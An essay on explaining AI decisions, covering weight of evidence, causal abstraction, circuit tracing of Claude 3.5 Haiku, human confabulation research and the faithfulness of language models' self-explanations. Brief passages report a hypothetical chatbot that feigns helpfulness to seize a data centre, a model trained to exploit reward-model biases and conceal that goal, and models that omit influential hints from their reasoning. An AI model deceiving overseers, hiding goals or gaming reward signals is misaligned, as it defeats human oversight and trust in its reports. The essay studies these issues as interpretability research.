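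Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, built such a system using the weight of evidence, which measures how strongly a fact supports a hypothesis:

weight = log [P(fact if the hypothesis is true) ÷ P(fact if it is false)].

A positive weight supports the hypothesis and a negative one counts against it. Suppose the loan officer considers the hypothesis that the applicant will repay. If 20% of past borrowers who repaid had debts like the applicant's, compared with 40% of those who defaulted, her debt has a weight of log(0.2 ÷ 0.4), or −0.69. If 30% of those who repaid had incomes like hers, compared with 20% of those who defaulted, her income has a weight of log(0.3 ÷ 0.2), or +0.41. The officer sees both weights and judges for herself whether the applicant will repay.

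In experiments, people made more accurate decisions with this approach than with a system that made recommendations or one that gave only explanations. They also relied on the AI less. However, they showed slightly more under-reliance than with recommendations, meaning they more often failed to follow the model when it was right.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* also supports explaining both the merits and the faults of a language model's answer. These explanations produced the least false trust, and people remained good at detecting wrong answers.

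Palta and colleagues found that arguments on both sides made right answers seem less likely and hardly changed the ratings of wrong ones. The gap between their ratings shrank from about 1.8 points to 1.0 for social questions, and from 1.9 to 1.5 for general ones. A language model can write equally fluent arguments for both sides even when the evidence strongly favors one. Weights of evidence may avoid this problem because they show how strong each fact is, but none of these studies compared them with written arguments.

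Herrewijnen and colleagues recommend that people treat a language model's explanations as arguments to evaluate. In medicine, for example, the model could present evidence for and against several diagnoses and leave the decision to the doctor. They still want the explanations to be faithful, because they think an unfaithful one is unsafe to act on. A doctor who receives a list of evidence can at least check each item against the patient's records, whether or not the model used that item.

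Weighing evidence takes time, and Miller accepts that recommendations may still be best when many decisions have to be made. A lender with thousands of applications a day is unlikely to have an officer consider the evidence for each one. Even if an officer did, evaluative AI would help the officer decide, but a refused applicant would still need an explanation.

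## What do explanations from inside a model add?

Checking the evidence a language model gives against a patient's records doesn't show whether the model used that evidence. To find out, researchers have to examine the model's computation. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, and each unit in a layer outputs a number, called its activation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, point out that in one sense we already know how a network works, because we can list every number and calculation. But nobody can understand such a list, so researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for a simpler algorithm that is still true of the network. Unlike people who study brains or economies, they can measure and change every part of the system exactly.

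Measuring a network's activations can show what information they contain, but not whether the network uses it. Researchers often make these measurements with a probe, a small model trained to work out some quantity, such as an applicant's age, from the activations. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output. A lender's network could likewise contain information about applicants' ages without using it in any decision.

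### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a network uses a part by inserting that part's activity from one run into another. Suppose the lender's network gives the same scores as the original formula, and a researcher thinks that certain units hold the applicant's debt. She can test this in five steps:

1. She runs the network on the neighbour, who has the same income and savings as the refused applicant but a debt of 8, and records the activations of those units.
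2. She runs the network on the refused applicant, whose debt is 10.
3. When the calculation reaches those units, she replaces their activations with the recorded ones.
4. She lets the later layers finish the calculation with the new values.
5. She compares the result with the network's usual output for the applicant.

If the units hold the debt and the network gets it from nowhere else, the score should rise from 55 to 63, and the refusal should become an approval. If nothing changes, the units may not matter, or other units may also hold the debt.

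A score of 63 wouldn't prove that the units represent debt, though. The two applicants differ only in debt, so units that represented the whole score would give the same result. The researcher would also have to swap activity between applicants who differ in other ways.

### Causal abstraction

Geiger and colleagues turn this kind of test into a definition. They write the hypothesised algorithm as a structural causal model and assign each variable a separate group of units, with a rule for reading the variable's value from their activations. They can ignore any leftover units. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if changing a group of units always has the same effect as making the matching change to the algorithm.

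Their example from 2021 is a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z, each from 0 to 9. A person might add the first two and then the third:

- S = x + y
- output = S + z

The hypothesis is that some part of the network, L, holds S. For the input (1, 2, 3), the output is 6. For (4, 5, 6), S is 9. If we set S to 9 while the algorithm is working on (1, 2, 3), its output becomes 9 + 3 = 12. So if L holds S, inserting L's activity from (4, 5, 6) into the network's run on (1, 2, 3) should also produce 12. Other hypotheses about L make their own predictions:

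| What L holds | Output after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing the network uses | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |
| x | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| x + y | 4 + 5 + 3 = 12 |
| y + z | 1 + 5 + 6 = 12 |
| x + y + z | 4 + 5 + 6 = 15 |

An output of 12 rules out most alternatives to L holding x + y, but not L holding y + z, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is 3 more than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). Taking L's activity from (7, 5, 6) would distinguish the two, since the output should be 15 if L holds x + y and 12 if it holds y + z. Geiger and colleagues require the network and the algorithm to agree for every pair of inputs. There are 1,000 possible inputs, so a complete test of L would take a million swaps. Researchers would also have to show that another part of the network holds z.

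When a network passes the test, we learn more than a feature attribution could show. An attribution would give L a single number for its contribution to the output, which wouldn't show that L combines x and y and leaves out z.

Real networks rarely fit an algorithm perfectly, so researchers report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, used this measure to study GPT-2 small, an early language model with 12 layers. They trained it until it could add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. They could locate each of the three numbers separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11.

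Between those layers, the hypothesis that GPT-2 has already added the first two numbers fit better than the same hypothesis about the other pairs. This is probably because GPT-2 can use x when it processes y, but not z, which comes later. But the hypothesis was only partly accurate. The model seemed to represent different quantities for different inputs, so Pîslar and colleagues combined several algorithms and applied each to the inputs it suited. They could make the combination more accurate by leaving more inputs unexplained.

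The hypothesis that part of the layer determines the total was perfectly accurate in every layer, but this does not show the order in which the model adds the numbers. Accuracy is therefore only informative if the hypothesis could easily have failed.

### How a language model added 36 and 59

Causal abstraction needs a hypothesis about how a network does something, and people may not guess the right one. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that generates hypotheses from the network's own activity. In a companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the same team at Anthropic used the method to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model released in October 2024.

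Single units are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated concepts. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for the layers that process information at each word, but kept the model's original attention, which moves information between words. The replacement has 30 million features, each of which ideally responds to one recognisable thing, such as a number that ends in 6. Only about 235 are active at a time.

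To explain a particular output, they build an attribution graph, a diagram of how the active internal features affected one another and the output. They first run the model on the prompt, copy its attention patterns, and add a correction wherever the replacement's activity differs from the model's. With these corrections, the replacement gives exactly the same output as the model on that prompt. They then calculate how much each internal feature contributed to each later one:

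contribution = activation of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later one.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of connections, so a program removes the parts that had little influence on the output. This typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and reduces the behaviour explained by 20%. People then label the remaining internal features by looking at texts that activate them, and group similar features together.

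The graph for "36 + 59" had a path for the rough size of the sum and another for its last digit. On the size path, internal features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated a feature for sums near 92. On the last-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated a feature for sums ending in 5. Together, the two paths produced 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

The last-digit path depends on internal features for particular pairs of digits, such as 6 and 9, much like the addition table children memorise. Ameisen and colleagues explain that the model needs this step because an internal feature adds up its inputs and becomes active if the total is high enough. If 1 + 4 and 2 + 3 both activate it, then 1 + 3 or 2 + 4 must activate it too, because both pairs of sums contain the same numbers in the same positions. So no internal feature can recognise every sum of 5 directly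 from the two numbers.

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers tested its predictions on the original model by reversing the activity of groups of internal features. Reversing the "ends in 6" group disrupted the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, which is about the right size but has the last digit of 9 + 9. Reversing the "ends in 9" group produced 91, although 6 + 6 would suggest 92. The experiments support the existence of separate paths, but researchers can't use the graph to predict the model's exact answer when they disturb one.

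Other tests showed that the model uses the same internal features outside arithmetic problems. In a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the feature for adding 6 and 9 helps predict the year of publication, since 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

The researchers also asked the model how it got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. But when they traced the answer 95 in this conversation, they found the same kinds of internal features as before. The explanation is partly right, because the model does combine 6 and 9 to get the last digit, but the size path estimates the sum directly instead of carrying a 1 to the tens.

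Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations written by people, but learned to add through a separate process, without such a method to copy. This would explain why the model's explanation is highly plausible but not very faithful. Someone who believed the explanation would still do well on an ordinary test of predicting the model's answers, because carrying the 1 gives the right answer and the model is usually right. Researchers can detect the mistake only by interfering with the computation.

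This was one conversation with one model. The graph is also incomplete, so the researchers can't rule out that some untraced part of the model carries the 1.

### What the graphs miss

Lindsey and colleagues found that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they published were successes, and even those cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

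One large gap in the graphs comes from attention. The researchers copy the attention patterns, so a graph can show what information moved between words but not why. For example, when asked when the Second World War ended, the model correctly chose B, 1945. The graph traced this answer to the letter B in the question but did not show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

The corrections leave another gap because nobody can interpret them. In one test, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled spelling, and the model refused. The graph consisted almost entirely of corrections at the scrambled words, so the researchers couldn't trace the refusal back to the request.

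The graphs also leave out inactive internal features, although some outputs depend on those features being inactive. By default, Claude 3.5 Haiku activates features for "can't answer" when someone asks a question. A famous name such as Michael Jordan suppresses them, which allows the model to answer. To explain why it answered, we need to know what suppressed those features.

The checks on the original model have their own limits. Ameisen and colleagues compared how strongly one internal feature influenced another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model, and found a rank correlation of 0.72, where 1 would be perfect agreement. When they altered the replacement model and the original in the same way, the effects were fairly similar one layer later but diverged a lot after many layers. In their case studies, they tended to intervene at whichever layers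 gave the largest effect, which made it easier to confirm a graph.

### Several explanations of one network

More than one explanation of a model's internals can pass every test. Suppose a network copies x, y and z into three separate units and adds them all in its last step. If we treat the units for x and y as one part, swapping that part's activity always has the effect predicted by the algorithm "add the first two numbers first". The algorithm "add the last two first" also passes every test if we treat the units for y and z as one part. Both algorithms are causal abstractions of this network, although it doesn't add any pair first.

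Another swap exposes the problem. If we replace only the unit for x, only x changes in the output, so the network can't yet have combined it with y. Pîslar and colleagues used similar tests to show that the early layers of GPT-2 had not started adding. But there may not always be a test that rules out all but one explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) raises this question about mechanistic interpretability in general, since several internal explanations can fit the same behaviour.

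The rules for reading variables from activations make the problem worse. A complicated enough rule can itself perform the computation that the hypothesis attributes to the network, just as someone free to choose the code book can find any message in a random string of letters. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) concludes that causal abstraction is vacuous unless researchers restrict these rules. In its experiments, flexible rules gave over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on networks with random weights. Those networks had not learned any algorithm, so the match must have come largely from the rules.

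One reply is to allow only simple rules. Most researchers already do this by assuming that networks store information linearly, so that a weighted sum of activations is enough to read it. But if a network stores something in a more complicated way, researchers need more flexible rules to find it, and with those rules they may find almost anything. They can at least run the same search on an untrained network. If the algorithm fits that network equally well, they have learned nothing from the search about what training produced.

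Another reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. The loan refusal had several correct explanations, and which was best depended on the contrast case. Geiger and colleagues make a similar point with a philosopher's example about a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. If we say that it pecked because the target was crimson, we wrongly suggest that it would have ignored a scarlet one. Both words describe the target, but "red" lets us predict what the bird would do in other cases. This reply works when the rival explanations predict the same effects of the changes we care about. It helps an auditor less when they conflict over whether a network uses applicants' ages.

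### Are internal explanations good for people?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi proposed in 2025 that researchers judge internal explanations by explanatory virtues, the qualities that philosophers of science look for in a good theory. These include accuracy, simplicity and the ability to unify many cases.

For attribution graphs, accuracy and simplicity conflict. Ameisen and colleagues measured how completely graphs of different sizes accounted for the model's activity on a prompt about an acronym. A graph with 236 nodes scored 0.87 out of 1 for completeness, while one with 27 nodes scored 0.58. The smaller graph is easier to read, but its readers can't tell how much it leaves out.

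The addition study does better on unification, because the internal feature for 6 and 9 helps explain both sums and journal references. But each graph covers only one prompt. The researchers also looked for connections that hold across all prompts, but these were mostly hard to understand.

Labels are another source of error. The researchers at first mislabelled the internal feature for 6 and 9 as one that recognises any sum ending in 5. They could correct this because they could check all 10,000 ways to add two numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every request that a model might refuse, so similar mistakes about refusals would be harder to catch.

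The researchers themselves judged which graphs gave satisfying insight, and Liquin and Lombrozo's experiments suggest that such judgments are more closely related to how much people think they have learned than to how much they have actually learned. Diagrams of a network's internal features might also appeal to people the way irrelevant details about the brain do, though that comparison is untested. Neither Anthropic paper reports testing whether the graphs help other people predict what the model will do.

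Most people would struggle to use explanations from inside a model. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) estimates that it takes a few hours to understand the graph of a model's computation for a prompt of only tens of words. A refused loan applicant would gain little from a graph of the lender's network, but she could benefit if an analyst used one to check that the explanation "because you owe 10,000" was faithful to the network before the lender sent it.

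Internal explanations may be most useful when a model's outputs don't reveal something important. *Procedural vs. Causal Understanding*, a forum post, describes a hypothetical chatbot that is friendly and helpful only so that its overseers will relax and let it seize control of a data centre. Until it got the chance, its answers could look just like those of an honest chatbot. In a real experiment, Anthropic trained a version of Claude to exploit biases in the models that score its answers. It tended not to reveal this goal when asked, but the researchers found internal features related to it.

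Anthropic had put that goal in the model, so the experiment doesn't show how often researchers would find a goal they weren't expecting. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their method could easily miss a dangerous computation, so failing to find one is only weak evidence that a model is safe.

### Putting internal findings into words

Some researchers are trying to produce explanations that are both readable and exact. Woods and colleagues answer a "why" question with inequalities that hold exactly in the region around the input. To keep the list short, their program deletes any inequality that follows from the others. The lender's original formula has only one region, so the refused applicant's list would contain a single inequality, that her score is below 60.

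To answer a "why not" question, the program moves between neighbouring regions until it reaches one that contains the other decision. It then looks for the smallest set of inequalities that separates the two decisions. This avoids mapping the whole network, which may be impossible. The number of regions can double with each extra unit, so a network with 30 units could have over a billion.

Even a short list of inequalities may be hard to follow, and Woods and colleagues say that researchers need to test explanations on real users. Their method also doesn't cover language models, which have attention and far more units.

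*CAuSE* (2025) aims for explanations in ordinary language. It draws on a training method developed by Geiger and colleagues, in which a second network learns to respond to swaps of internal activity as the original network does. After each pair of matching swaps, the training penalises any difference between the two networks' output probabilities. This ties the second network to the original more closely than copying its outputs would. But the explanations can still describe the process badly even when the two networks respond alike to swaps, so researchers need to test the explanations too.

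### Models that people can read directly

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that, for high-stakes decisions, people should stop explaining opaque models and use models they can understand. An explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, because if it were always right, it could replace the model. If the lender keeps the one-line formula, nobody has to check whether a separate explanation is faithful.

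Rudin also disputes the common belief that readable models are less accurate. When the data consist of meaningful quantities, such as income and debt, she thinks a carefully built simple model can often predict about as well as an opaque one. If so, using a neural network gains the lender little accuracy and makes its refusals harder to contest.

Lipton objects that even a linear formula can be too long or too misleading to understand. Another objection is that people may game a readable formula, which matters to a lender but is a weak reason to keep a court's model secret.

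The more serious objection is that readable models may not be accurate enough for some tasks. Woods and colleagues note that engineers often copy a neural network into a simpler, readable model, but that the copy performs significantly worse and may not reflect how the original works. A lender could use the copy to make decisions and explain them faithfully, but the decisions would be worse. Using the copy only to explain the original network's decisions would raise the problem Rudin describes, because the explanations might not match how the network works.

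A lender can test this objection by building both kinds of model and comparing their predictions, but for language there may be no readable model to compare. A calculator adds 36 and 59 by rules anyone can check, but it can't detect that a reference to volume 36 of *Polymer* requires addition.

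## Can people and language models report why they decided as they did?

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it described the method children learn at school, although it had used a different one. Psychologists documented similar mistakes in people's explanations of their own decisions long before language models existed.

### People who misreport their reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

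In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first example they could think of for various categories, such as detergents. Memorising the pairs doubled how often students gave related answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they almost never mentioned them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the experimenters asked specifically about the pairs, about a third of the students said the pairs had probably affected their answers. Even these reports were unreliable, because for some answers far more students reported an effect than the pairs could have affected.

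People also cite factors that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, in which a drunk woman accidentally drowns her baby. Leaving out a description of the baby's messy crib made no detectable difference to the scene's emotional impact. Yet 86% of the students who had read the description said it had increased the impact.

Nisbett and Wilson think people in these situations explain a decision by judging which causes would plausibly lead to it, not by looking back at how they made it. A man who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may have asked himself why people enjoy parties and checked that no one he hated was there. His answer may well be right, but only because the usual reason happened to apply.

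If this is how people find their reasons, outsiders should be able to guess them. Nisbett and Bellows tested this by giving participants a file on a woman applying for a job as a counsellor. The experimenters varied five facts, including whether she was attractive and whether she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk. Participants rated her on four qualities and estimated how much each fact had affected each rating. Observers who had not seen the file guessed what the effects would be. The table shows how closely the participants' reports correlated with these guesses and the real effects.

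| Quality rated | Correlation with observers' guesses | Correlation with real effects |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Likeability | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Participants were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers (0.98), who had no decision of their own to look back on. Neither group did well on the other qualities. But each correlation compares averages for only five facts, so the low ones are imprecise. Averages can also hide individuals who knew what had swayed them, and critics who reanalysed the data found evidence that participants had some access to their own thinking.

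Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge other weaknesses. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, although their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who said "Tide is the best-known detergent" may have been partly right, because the word pair might not have brought an obscure brand to mind.

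*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision process with the process itself. A shopper might accurately report that she compared the stockings one by one and that the last pair seemed the softest. She would be wrong only about why it seemed softest, which she may never have been able to observe.

Even if people know their own thoughts, someone who asks "why?" usually also wants to know what caused those thoughts. In another of Nisbett and Wilson's experiments, students watched an interview with a teacher who had a European accent and behaved either warmly or coldly. Those who saw the cold version disliked his accent more, and insisted that their dislike of the accent had made them like him less, when in fact their dislike of him had made them dislike the accent. A loan officer could likewise remember correctly that an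 applicant had seemed unreliable, without knowing that the applicant's accent had given her that impression.

### Explaining a choice they never made

The stocking study shows that position influenced the shoppers as a group, but not which shoppers it influenced. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving false reasons. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand participants the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

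The experimenters made 354 such swaps. Participants noticed 13% of them immediately, and no more than 26% if we include swaps they claimed afterwards to have noticed. Swaps between faces that looked very different were no easier to notice. Participants noticed more swaps when they had unlimited time to choose.

Some of the participants' reasons could not have been the real ones. For example, a man who had chosen a photograph of a blonde woman, but was handed one of a dark-haired woman, might say he had chosen her for her dark hair. Other participants cited a feature of their original choice, such as a smile, while holding a picture of someone solemn, so they must have remembered something about the decision. Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the reasons for swapped choices just as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real ones.

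Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely give false reasons. Johansson and colleagues suggest that confabulation may be normal and that truthful reports may be what need explaining. Their results don't require that conclusion, because the reasons people gave for choices they had actually made may have been true. But they do show that listeners can't rely on confidence or detail to tell a true reason from a false one.

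### When people are right

Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013), in *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings?*, repeated the experiment with one change. For one of each participant's three swaps, the experimenter returned the photograph face down and began a guided interview. The interviewer helped participants recall the moment they chose, including what they had seen, heard and felt, and brought them back to it whenever they started giving general justifications. Participants noticed 80% of these swaps. Without the interview, they noticed about as few as participants in the original study had.

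People can therefore recall much more about a choice than they do when someone asks them to justify it. But to notice a swap, they only need to remember which face they chose, which they could do without knowing why they preferred it. Describing the choice before seeing the photograph again may also have strengthened their memory of the face.

Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, tested people's knowledge of their reasons more directly. Participants chose between options that differed in several ways, such as rental homes, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers used computational models to infer from the choices how each person had decided. For example, someone who repeatedly accepts a much smaller flat to save a little rent must care more about rent than size, so a report of the opposite would be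 wrong. Across five studies, people's accuracy varied a lot but was often high, and higher than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

These results are compatible with the stocking study. A tenant knows that rent and size are relevant, whereas few shoppers would suspect that position matters. Nisbett and Wilson also expected people to be right when the real cause is plausible. Their theory is harder to defend if people with different priorities each describe their own correctly, because a general idea of how people choose flats wouldn't tell a tenant how she differs from other tenants. People seem to know fairly well how they weighed the things they considered, but not what else influenced them. A loan officer might correctly report that she cared more about debt than income, without realising that she is stricter late in the day.

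### Hints that language models leave out

Researchers can test a language model much as Nisbett and Wilson tested students. They change the model's answer by adding something to the question, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", and check whether the model's explanation mentions the addition. Turpin and colleagues published an early test of this kind in 2023. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the explanations in that test left out features that had influenced the answers.

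The models of 2023 are now far out of date, and newer ones often write out their reasoning before they answer. Anthropic's 2025 paper *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* tested whether such models mention the hints they use, and found that they did not always do so.

Cheah and colleagues point out that Anthropic's test considers only cases in which the hint changed the answer. A model that mentioned every hint would pass, even if most of the hints had made no difference. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for a counterfactual, such as "I would have approved the loan if you had owed 8,750", which they can check by running the model again with that debt.

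### Counterfactuals that models write about themselves

In *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025) tested such claims with seven language models, the newest released by OpenAI in 2025. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether a patient had heart disease. Each case was a short written description of two to four features, such as a person's age and education.

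The researchers then asked the model to change the description so that it would have made the opposite prediction, and gave it the new description in a fresh conversation. Each of the three datasets covered every combination of the allowed values in fewer than 2,000 cases, so the researchers could get the model's prediction for every possible case and find the one nearest to the original with the opposite prediction. They used "excess distance" to mean how much farther the model's new description was from the original than this nearest case was, on a scale where 1 is the distance between the two most different cases in the dataset.

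The table compares a plain request for a counterfactual with a request for the smallest change that would work. The figures for o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, are for income, houses and heart disease, in that order.

| Measure | Plain request | Request for the smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Valid counterfactuals, all models, income data | 97% | 36% |
| Excess distance of o3's valid counterfactuals | 0.16, 0.42, 0.50 | 0.02, 0.01, 0.02 |
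| Nearest counterfactual found, all models and datasets | 2.9% | 14.9% |

When given a plain request, the models usually changed far too much. When o3 had to turn a cheaper house into one worth more than $1.5 million, it chose the largest house the data allowed (four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet) in 46% of cases. Anyone who knows that bigger houses cost more could have given that answer without knowing anything about o3.

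When the researchers asked for the smallest change, the models usually changed too little to alter the decision. The share of o3's counterfactuals that were valid fell from 100% to about 40%. The models' valid counterfactuals were close to the nearest possible ones, but mainly because small edits succeed only when a case is already near the decision boundary.

Suppose a language model made the same decisions as the lender's formula. It would make the first kind of mistake if it told the refused applicant that she would have got the loan with an income of 100,000 and no debt, which is true but of little use. It would make the second if it told her that cutting her debt to 9,500 would have been enough. Her score would then be 80 + 15 − 38 = 57, so she could pay off 500 and be refused again. The second mistake is worse because the explanation sounds precise and gives her a reason to act.

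Mayne and colleagues tested whether unstable predictions explained the models' failures by rewording the income question in 50 ways for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. Of its invalid counterfactuals, 91.4% remained invalid under every wording. The models could also calculate the distances they needed. The most likely remaining explanation is that they could not predict their own decisions well enough.

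Mayne and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's general ability and its success at this task. But in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) found that larger models succeeded much more often. They had ten models edit film reviews or pairs of sentences to change the models' own classifications. The correlation between size and success was 0.87, and success rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in size. Larger models also made more of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence for the classification.

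The studies' results may differ because Kalyvas and colleagues included models with as few as one billion parameters, which may be bad at editing text, while the smallest model in the other study had 27 billion. Their task was also easier in one respect, since changing "terrible" to "great" will reverse most classifications of a film review. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how close each edit was to the original text, but not whether a smaller edit would have worked. Their results therefore show that larger models are better at changing their own classifications, but not whether they can identify the smallest edit needed to do so.

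Kalyvas and colleagues also asked models to identify the main reasons for a classification before editing the text. The edits became more plausible, in that they were smaller and agreed better with the words people had marked, but less faithful, because they changed the classification less often. Comparing the explanations only with human ones would have made the prompt look like an improvement. The request seems to have led the models to choose what people would consider good reasons, much as Nisbett and Wilson think people do when asked to explain themselves.

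### Better than an observer's guess?

Nisbett and Wilson's comparison with observers is useful for language models too. A model's accurate self-explanation is evidence of self-knowledge only if an outsider with the same general knowledge could not have guessed the same explanation. An outsider could have guessed both the largest house in the dataset and the replacement of "terrible" with "great", so neither is such evidence.

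Researchers can make guessing harder by training a model to have particular preferences and then asking it what they are. They know the right answers, and the model can't work them out just from what most people prefer. Plunkett and colleagues reported in 2025 that language models could describe preferences acquired in training. Morris and colleagues had a similar result with human participants, who could often describe how they weighed their options.

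Self-explanations could also be useful without special self-knowledge. In another paper, published in 2026, Mayne and different colleagues reported that self-explanations can help predict a model's behaviour. A refused applicant who wants to know what the model will do next year may not care whether its explanation came from introspection or a good guess. An auditor looking for a hidden influence has more reason to care, because a good guess will usually leave out whatever is surprising about the model.

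Cheah and colleagues tried to train models to disclose such influences. In one of their examples, a model reads that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report and predicts that he did it to be helpful. When the researchers change the text to say that Jordan "secretly" stayed late, the model predicts that he wanted to take the credit. A faithful explanation should mention "secretly" because the word changed the answer, and should leave it out if it had made no difference.

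To measure this over many cases, they use φ, the correlation between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. Quillien and Lucas use the same calculation to rate causes. Suppose the word changed the answer in 100 cases and not in another 100, and a model mentions it in 80 of the first group and 20 of the second. The word changes the answer in 50% of all cases, the model mentions it in 50%, and both happen in 40%, so φ = (0.4 − 0.5 × 0.5) ÷ (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.6. A model that always mentions the word gets 0, so a model can't score well by mentioning everything.

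The researchers trained two fairly small models, Llama3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, in two ways. The first taught them to answer yes or no when asked whether an inserted word had changed their answer. The models got much better at this, but their explanations still didn't mention the word. The second used reinforcement learning to reward explanations that mentioned the word only when it had changed the answer. On new questions, φ rose from near zero to 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. If the explanations mentioned the word half the time, a φ of 0.536 would mean that they were right in about 77% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing.

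Training on hints about what someone believes also seemed to help, but the paper reports identical scores for both training methods, 0.664 and 0.607, which may be a mistake. The improvement carried over to questions from other datasets, but much less to other kinds of influence. After training on inserted words, Llama scored only 0.178 on hints about people's beliefs, and Qwen showed no transfer.

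Some of the gain may not come from better explanations. Before training, the researchers recorded which words changed each model's answers, and they did not update the record afterwards. Training can also change a model's decisions, so those decisions may have come to match the record more closely. The trained models' explanations were also shorter, perhaps because a model that writes less is less likely to mention a word it shouldn't.

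Even a real gain could have come from the model learning which kinds of words usually change answers. That would be a better theory of its own behaviour, like the theories Nisbett and Wilson attribute to people, but not introspection. Researchers could test this by training a second model on the first one's record. If the second model predicted what influenced the first model's answers as well as the first model did, the first would have shown no special knowledge of itself.

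### Do the tests suit language models?

Herrewijnen and colleagues object that most tests of faithfulness rely on assumptions that aren't true of language models. One is that a model always gives the same answer to the same input. Language models often don't, so a changed answer may be due to chance.

Removing a comma can change a language model's answer, which contradicts another assumption, that small changes to the input matter to the model only if they matter to people. If inserting almost any word would have changed the prediction about Jordan, it is misleading to say that "secretly" was the cause, and a model that doesn't mention that word has not necessarily hidden anything.

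Tests that delete the words an explanation cites can also give misleading results. A language model may still give the same answer by relying on what it learned in training, or it may refuse to answer or respond to something odd about the edited text. Even asking for an explanation can change the decision the model is supposed to explain.

These problems affect some tests more than others. Mayne and colleagues reduced the randomness for six of their seven models, used complete and natural descriptions, and checked the stability of one model's predictions with reworded questions, so chance or a stray comma is unlikely to explain most of the failures they found. Tests that insert a single word are more vulnerable. Researchers could improve them by also inserting several unrelated words in the same place, repeating each run, and counting "secretly" as an influence only if it changed the answer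 more often than the unrelated words did.

Herrewijnen and colleagues also concede that an unchanged answer can be evidence against an explanation. If a model's stated reason for rating a review as positive is the word "great", but the rating is the same without that word, the model may have relied on something else. Another possibility is that the review contained several words that were each enough for a positive rating, as with the applicant who had both missed a payment and recently changed jobs.

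### A double standard?

Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that people hold algorithms to a higher standard of transparency than they hold one another. If a loan officer refuses an applicant because "you owe too much", people don't ask what happened in her brain, although the experiments with stockings and photographs suggest that her reason may be a guess. When a language model gives the same reason, critics often want to know what happened in its layers. Going back to human officers wouldn't meet this demand, because they can't show what happened in their brains either.

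One reply is that the reasons people give are more accurate than the argument implies. Participants in the study by Morris and colleagues often described accurately how they had weighed their options, and weighing income, savings and debt is a loan officer's main task. The stocking study is more relevant to influences that she doesn't think of as reasons, such as an applicant's accent.

People also understand one another better than they understand language models. Nisbett and Wilson claim only that people sometimes apply everyday theories about behaviour in the wrong case, not that most of these theories are wrong. When a loan officer gives debt as the reason for a decision, it may well be true, because debt tends to worry people who lend money. The same explanation from a language model is weaker evidence, because the model learned from people's writing which reasons sound right, but its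 decisions may depend on things that would never affect a person, such as punctuation.

One language model can decide thousands of loan applications, so an influence that nobody has noticed can affect them all in the same way, whereas the quirks of individual loan officers may partly cancel out. An officer can also be held responsible for the reason she gives. If she refuses one applicant for owing 10,000, her manager can ask why she approved another who owed more. Nobody has to answer for a language model's explanation of its decision unless the lender accepts that explanation as its own.

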